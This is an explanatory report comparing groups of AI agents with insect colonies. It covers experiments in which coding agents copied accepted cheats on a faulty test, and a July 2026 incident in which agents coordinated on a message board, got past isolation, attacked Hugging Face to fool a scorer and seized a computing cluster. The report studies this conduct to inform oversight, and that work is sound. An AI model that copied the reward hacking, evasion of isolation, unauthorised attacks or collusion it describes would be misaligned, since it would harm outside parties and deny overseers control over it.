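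Teammates in a live team work on the same problem, so an agent that sees a cheat may then cheat because the problem makes it easy, not because of what it saw. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied their number. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
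| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Permission or method

Group members who see a teammate's cheat accepted might conclude that cheating is allowed, or they might simply learn how to do it. To separate these two effects, Vaid kept the cheat and changed its context.

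| Change to the record or instructions | Model | Cheated before the change | Cheated after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 88% |
| Removed the sentence on how acceptance works | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 81% |
| Added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| Added that the record was for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
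| Added that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |

Permission clearly matters, since the audit line reduced cheating even though the code stayed in view. But two-thirds of agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so permission can't be the whole explanation. Seeing code that worked probably also helped them cheat. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though that reasoning may leave out what caused their choice.

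In another experiment, an AI reviewer that was a copy of the same model as the workers read each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheating submissions, so there was no sign of copies covering for one another. But the rejected submissions stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat.

Honeybees, by contrast, eat forbidden eggs. Among ants, leaving such eggs in place seems to weaken policing. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that when researchers kept worker ants with worker-laid eggs, the share of such eggs that survived a day rose from 4 per cent to 77 per cent over nine weeks. Among ants kept with queen-laid eggs, it reached only 24 per cent. Probably the ants were learning a familiar smell and the agents were reading a working solution, but both results support removing a rejected cheat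 so that other group members don't encounter it. Vaid has not tested whether this would stop cheating from spreading.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite a warning.

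Cheating sometimes carried over to another problem. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The weights never changed, so the tendency lay mostly in the conversation, and starting a new one removed most of it.

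### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. When they posted warnings, it was 12 per cent at the same point.

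The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. Only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose could see its code at first, yet 11 per cent, or about 21 in each network, cheated straight away. A follow-up experiment may explain why, since 14 per cent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had no cheat to copy.

No agents cheated on a second problem, which accounted for a third of the sessions in the network experiment. Whether cheating spreads in a network therefore depends heavily on the task. The comparison between 44 and 2 per cent is also weaker evidence than the planted records, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random after the start.

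Other limits apply to the whole study. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Language models made the final decision about what counted as cheating, though without knowing which condition an agent had been in. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in every round. Counting each agent once in the two experiments with the most rounds reduces the total to about 12,400, which is still plenty to detect differences this large.

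The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How this differs from an ant trail

Cheating in these teams spread by positive feedback, since each accepted cheat made the next one more likely, but the first cheat had a far stronger effect than the first ant on a trail. In the choice function for Argentine ants, with h = 20 and a = 2, one ant on the left branch raises the next ant's chance of going left from 50 to 52 per cent. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent, and two more added only 8 points. A colony can ignore a few stray marks, but an operator who waits for a pattern of cheating to build up in a shared record would act too late.

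Scent also fades, while a record lasts until someone deletes it. Warnings worked somewhat like the bees' stop signals, and in the model of bee voting it is also hard for those signals to move a group that has already committed. An ant that meets a strong trail has no instruction to stay off it, but the agents had such an instruction and mostly disregarded it once they saw that a cheat had been accepted.

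### Whether good agents make a good group

Bariach and Law define "unruly swarms" as populations that stay unpredictable even if each agent is aligned. They expect such swarms because agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. People have norms, reputations and laws that make restraint worthwhile even when others cheat. Agents mostly lack these, so well-behaved agents may lose out to those that cheat. Bariach and Law conclude that shaping the conditions under which agents interact deserves as much investment as training each model.

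Vaid's results support part of this argument. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone, without the sentence about acceptance, would have seen 7 per cent cheating and could then have had 94 per cent in a team. But an agent that cheats as soon as it sees someone else get away with it may not have been well behaved to begin with. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest when shown the same record, so training a single model can sometimes produce good behaviour that lasts when others cheat.

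The planted records also show that testing agents one at a time can reveal more than Bariach and Law's definition suggests, if the tester shows each agent what it would see in a group. Such tests would still miss some effects, like the preference in Ashery and colleagues' letter-matching game that appeared only after agents had met one another several times.

There is less evidence that honest agents will lose out. In Vaid's experiments, the tests did accept cheats and reject correct code, but the agents were not competing, and no honest agent lost its place to one that cheated. Testing the claim would require a setting in which agents whose code is rejected get less work or fewer resources over time.

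Honeybees offer some support for the remedy. Each worker has a reason to cheat, and some do, but the colony raises almost no workers' sons because conditions in the hive make cheating fail. No single authority enforces this. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) likewise prefers that AI agents be governed by several institutions with different powers rather than by one sovereign. He thinks a few platforms may instead govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms.

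### Harmony in the group and benefit to people

Honeybees cooperate partly because they are related and partly because workers police one another by eating eggs that other workers lay. AI agents from different companies have neither the kinship nor the policing, and even copies of one model may be working for opposite sides in a negotiation. People who compare AI agents to a hive sometimes overestimate how smoothly the agents will work together.

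Cooperation among agents is not always good for people. Cape honeybee clones serve their own lineage and harm the colony that feeds them. Anderson describes agents from Anthropic that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In another case, hackers split an attack among sub-agents to get around safeguards. A sub-agent that sees only a harmless-looking part of such an attack can cooperate perfectly and still do damage, so making agents more cooperative would not have helped.

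A shared reward or better rules may help when agents work against one another. If they cooperate in something harmful, people need to see what the agents are doing and limit what they can do together. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues argue that using groups of agents can even improve safety when designers limit each agent's abilities and resources and combine the agents in ways people can understand.

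Cutting all contact between agents would stop cheats from spreading, but agents would also lose the record that lets them build on one another's work. Vaid suggests keeping the record and labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which agents can't write code to fit. In his experiments, hidden tests would have kept the label off a program that passed the visible test only by returning the wrong answer that test expected.

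## The OpenAI agents of July 2026: swarm, tribe or organisation

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a security test in which each agent, working alone, was supposed to break into practice software. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got past their isolation and the checks on them by exploiting flaws in software they shared and in outside services. Commentators have called the group a swarm, a tribe and a civilisation.

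Most of what outsiders know about how the group worked comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account on the same day.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

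According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck on an impossible task and left a short request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model. Wijk and colleagues suggest the shared model may be why agents often understood messages that looked too brief to make sense.

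The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them. They spent most of the following days looking for a way to fool it, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

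### How much one agent directed

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and this successor began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent.

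Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* overstates this agent's control when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with the agent as the new boss. The agent's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. It gave some orders in the attack but seemed to become less involved when the agents it had sent to look for one particular connection found nothing.

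The attack also spread too fast for assignments to explain most of its growth. Only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents look at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their stated reasons, of which each could have several.

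| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning favours | 21 |

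Nearly all of them looked for something that could help with their own task, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

The agents developed a few words for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to reject a proposal, and STOP to call off an action. They also claimed ownership of particular jobs and files.

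These conventions sometimes worked well. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it had also found the login details that helped start the attack.

In another case, a team had agreed that only one agent would change a shared file. The file disappeared and that agent did not answer. A teammate looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

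One agent allowed others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD and suspected that a reckless or malicious agent was responsible. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a queue and ignored requests to pause.

The conventions could also override an agent's doubts. One agent recognised that it should not harm systems outside the test, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

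On 13 July, after an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

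Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs but might give the others useful information. Early on, one volunteered to try something that might crash it and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Later, the coordinating successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left. One agent could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another had promised to take part but tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the information could "save hundreds". The agent decided to keep its promise, but it is unclear whether it carried out the experiment.

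Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version shortly before submitting its work, because it judged the possible benefit too small to justify the risk to its task. These cases show that agents would help others when doing so seemed to risk little, but are weaker evidence that agents would give up a good chance of success.

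### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their account mostly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI excluded from the report's scope the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that no removal mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

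They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They could not question the internal model that most of the agents ran on. They also had to estimate when most actions took place, because the records gave times only for the start and end of each run.

Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on that model. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the group seem more impressive and coordinated than it was. The message counts are therefore firmer evidence about its organisation than the accounts of teamwork, although software also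 did the counting and sorting.

### Compared with ants, bees and wolves

Each animal group resembles part of what the agents did.

| What the agents did | Closest animal behaviour | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Left messages that guided later agents | Ants laying trails (stigmergy) | Agents could read distant messages, and the messages did not fade |
| Joined work that was succeeding | Ants recruited to food | One demonstrated success drew in hundreds of agents |
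| Used HOLD, VETO and STOP | Honeybee stop signals | A single veto could be enough, and it could give a reason |
| Let a few members start much of the work | Breeding wolves leading a pack | Coordinators sent written orders to agents they had never met |
| Wrote plans, handed over notes and argued | None | — |

The board was more like an ant trail than an office because an agent that found the messages could start work at once, without being introduced to the group. The warning not to repeat a fatal experiment worked much like the "no entry" scent that keeps Pharaoh ants off a branch. But the warning also described what had happened, so agents could look for a safer way to do the same thing.

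An agent could announce a plan on the board and proceed if nobody objected. This is almost the reverse of the bees' quorum, which requires active support. Silence is poor evidence of agreement in a large group whose members check their messages at different times, especially after 40 seconds.

A wolf pack can replace a lost leader, as the Druid Peak pack did, but the new male had no written record to learn from. The successor to PHASEONE10841 could read its predecessor's notes, so it learned what others had already tried and could begin where they had stopped.

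Persuasion is even harder to match with animal behaviour. A bee can dance longer for a site, but she can't tell a doubtful scout that it made a promise or has nothing left to lose. A model that predicts each agent's behaviour from the number of messages around it would not capture persuasion, because two messages of the same length can have opposite effects.

No agent directed the whole group, so in that respect it was a swarm in the strict sense. But its members had more than local information, and several held plans for large parts of the work. The group looks most like a loose organisation of volunteers, in which newcomers choose their own work, a few busy members give out jobs, and nobody can make the others obey.

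### The dispute over names

Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, argues that the agents formed a tribe. In his account, swarms arise when members react to their neighbours, while human tribes also build up shared knowledge. People imitate their peers, which creates norms. They admire and copy prestigious members, which creates ideals and a willingness to sacrifice, and they preserve old customs, which creates institutions. He finds all three behaviours in the agents' commands, risky experiments and signed messages.

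The spread of personal mailboxes supports his point about imitation. One agent made a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, which apparently hadn't seen the first mailbox, made its own because the main board was too crowded. Agents working on the same task began to use it. Several hours after that, an agent outside this group saw a mailbox, called it a "new convention" in its reasoning and copied it.

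The case for ideals of sacrifice is weaker, since many volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost. The evidence for institutions covers only a few days, though a later wave of agents found the board and also began signing. Morris also compares the agents' attempts to alter their records with how people manage their reputations. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not to impress people.

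Morris thinks these behaviours emerged spontaneously. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks. The agents' model had presumably also learned from a great deal of human writing about teams, vetoes and promises. The speed with which the agents developed institutions may therefore reflect what they had already learned more than how quickly a new culture can form.

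Others kept the word "swarm" or chose another animal metaphor. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" to refer to unpredictability, so their term allows for leaders and institutions. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, uses "colony" to make the point that models can accomplish more together than alone. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* discusses a metaphor that researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio coined before the incident. The metaphor emphasises that a group of AI agents can behave unpredictably without an obvious leader, although the article points out that some systems have orchestrators.

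The names can be used together, as when *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026) applies both "swarm" and "culture" to the incident. Dwarkesh Patel divides the events into three successive "civilizations", a label that Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls controversial. Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between those who see the start of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see an ordinary failure involving badly isolated software and exposed passwords. Both sides could be partly right, since poor isolation explains how the agents could meet but not why they then divided up work.

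In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) argues that typical products called agent swarms, in which a program splits up a job, are better described as "a prompt management strategy". This description fits many products, but he later added a note that it could give the wrong impression of the Hugging Face attack. No program had set up the agents' collaboration in July.

### Whether calling themselves a swarm mattered

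OpenAI reports that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". One writer discussing the incident online asked whether the word "swarm" had changed their behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm might start to think of itself as a member, act accordingly and write similar messages. Later agents would then see the word more often, a form of positive feedback. "Swarm" also suggests locusts and overwhelming attacks, so it might encourage more destructive behaviour than "team" would.

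This is possible, but the published quotations can't show it. An agent may have called the group a swarm because hundreds of agents were already attacking the same target. Many agents also used neutral words such as "peers".

A commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that agents helped others because they expected help in return. Some did make such bargains. For example, one offered to watch over another's task if the other did the same for it. But Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up a very small part of the activity. They also did not notice agents leaving the work to others, which might have happened if agents had helped only because they expected favours. And an agent about to end its own run has little reason to expect repayment.

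A shared goal explains more of the evidence than either idea. Agents with impossible tasks shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, so a discovery by one could help them all. Reading that others were already taking part also seems to have weakened some agents' restraint, much as seeing an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued partly because "peers" were "doing it".

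Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the situation in a sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "swarm" shapes behaviour | Replace it with "other agents" in every message | Fewer agents join in |
| Agents trade favours | Tell agents that nobody can repay them | Agents share much less |
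| Agents share a goal | Give them tasks with nothing in common | Joint projects shrink |
| The group has tribal norms | Replace the founders with newcomers | The newcomers keep the conventions, even at a cost to themselves |
| The group depends on its coordinators | Remove only the coordinators | The remaining agents get much less done |

Even if several of these explanations passed their tests, the results would show how much each contributed. The records of one incident can't show that, but they could show whether agents changed their behaviour before or after they first read the word "swarm".

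### What stopped the agents

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven agents that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, as one would expect if the group had depended on them.

The fall doesn't prove this, because many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack had failed to produce useful information about the scorer. If half the members of a group disappear, the number of messages will probably fall by about half even if none of them was a leader. It would be better to compare how much each remaining agent did before and after the coordinators left. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, though they suspect something outside the group stopped them.

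Later events suggest that the remaining agents could manage without those coordinators. On 13 July another agent took on an important coordinating role, and agents gained administrator access to the software that hosted the message board. According to OpenAI, agents had gained control of one of its research computing clusters by 19 July. The outside investigators did not study that week, so it is unclear how the agents were organised by then.

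Deleting the messages had not solved the problem either. OpenAI rebuilt the shared software in early July, which erased an earlier board, but new agents were exchanging messages again within a day of OpenAI restarting the tests. An ant colony can lay a new trail when the old one disappears, and these agents could likewise rebuild their board as long as they had somewhere to write.

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July after a security alert. OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could stop them even if the group had no leader to remove.

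A false order to the agents might have worked early on, because anyone who could write to the board could use any name. An operator could have posted a HOLD under a respected coordinator's name. Nobody is known to have tried this, and by 13 July signed messages would have made it harder. Morris's distinction between a swarm and a tribe matters here because a group that checks who gives an order is harder for an informed minority to steer, even one working for the group's owner.

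People could have read the agents' messages and reasoning, which they cannot do with an ant trail. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software when it already knew about the incident. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.
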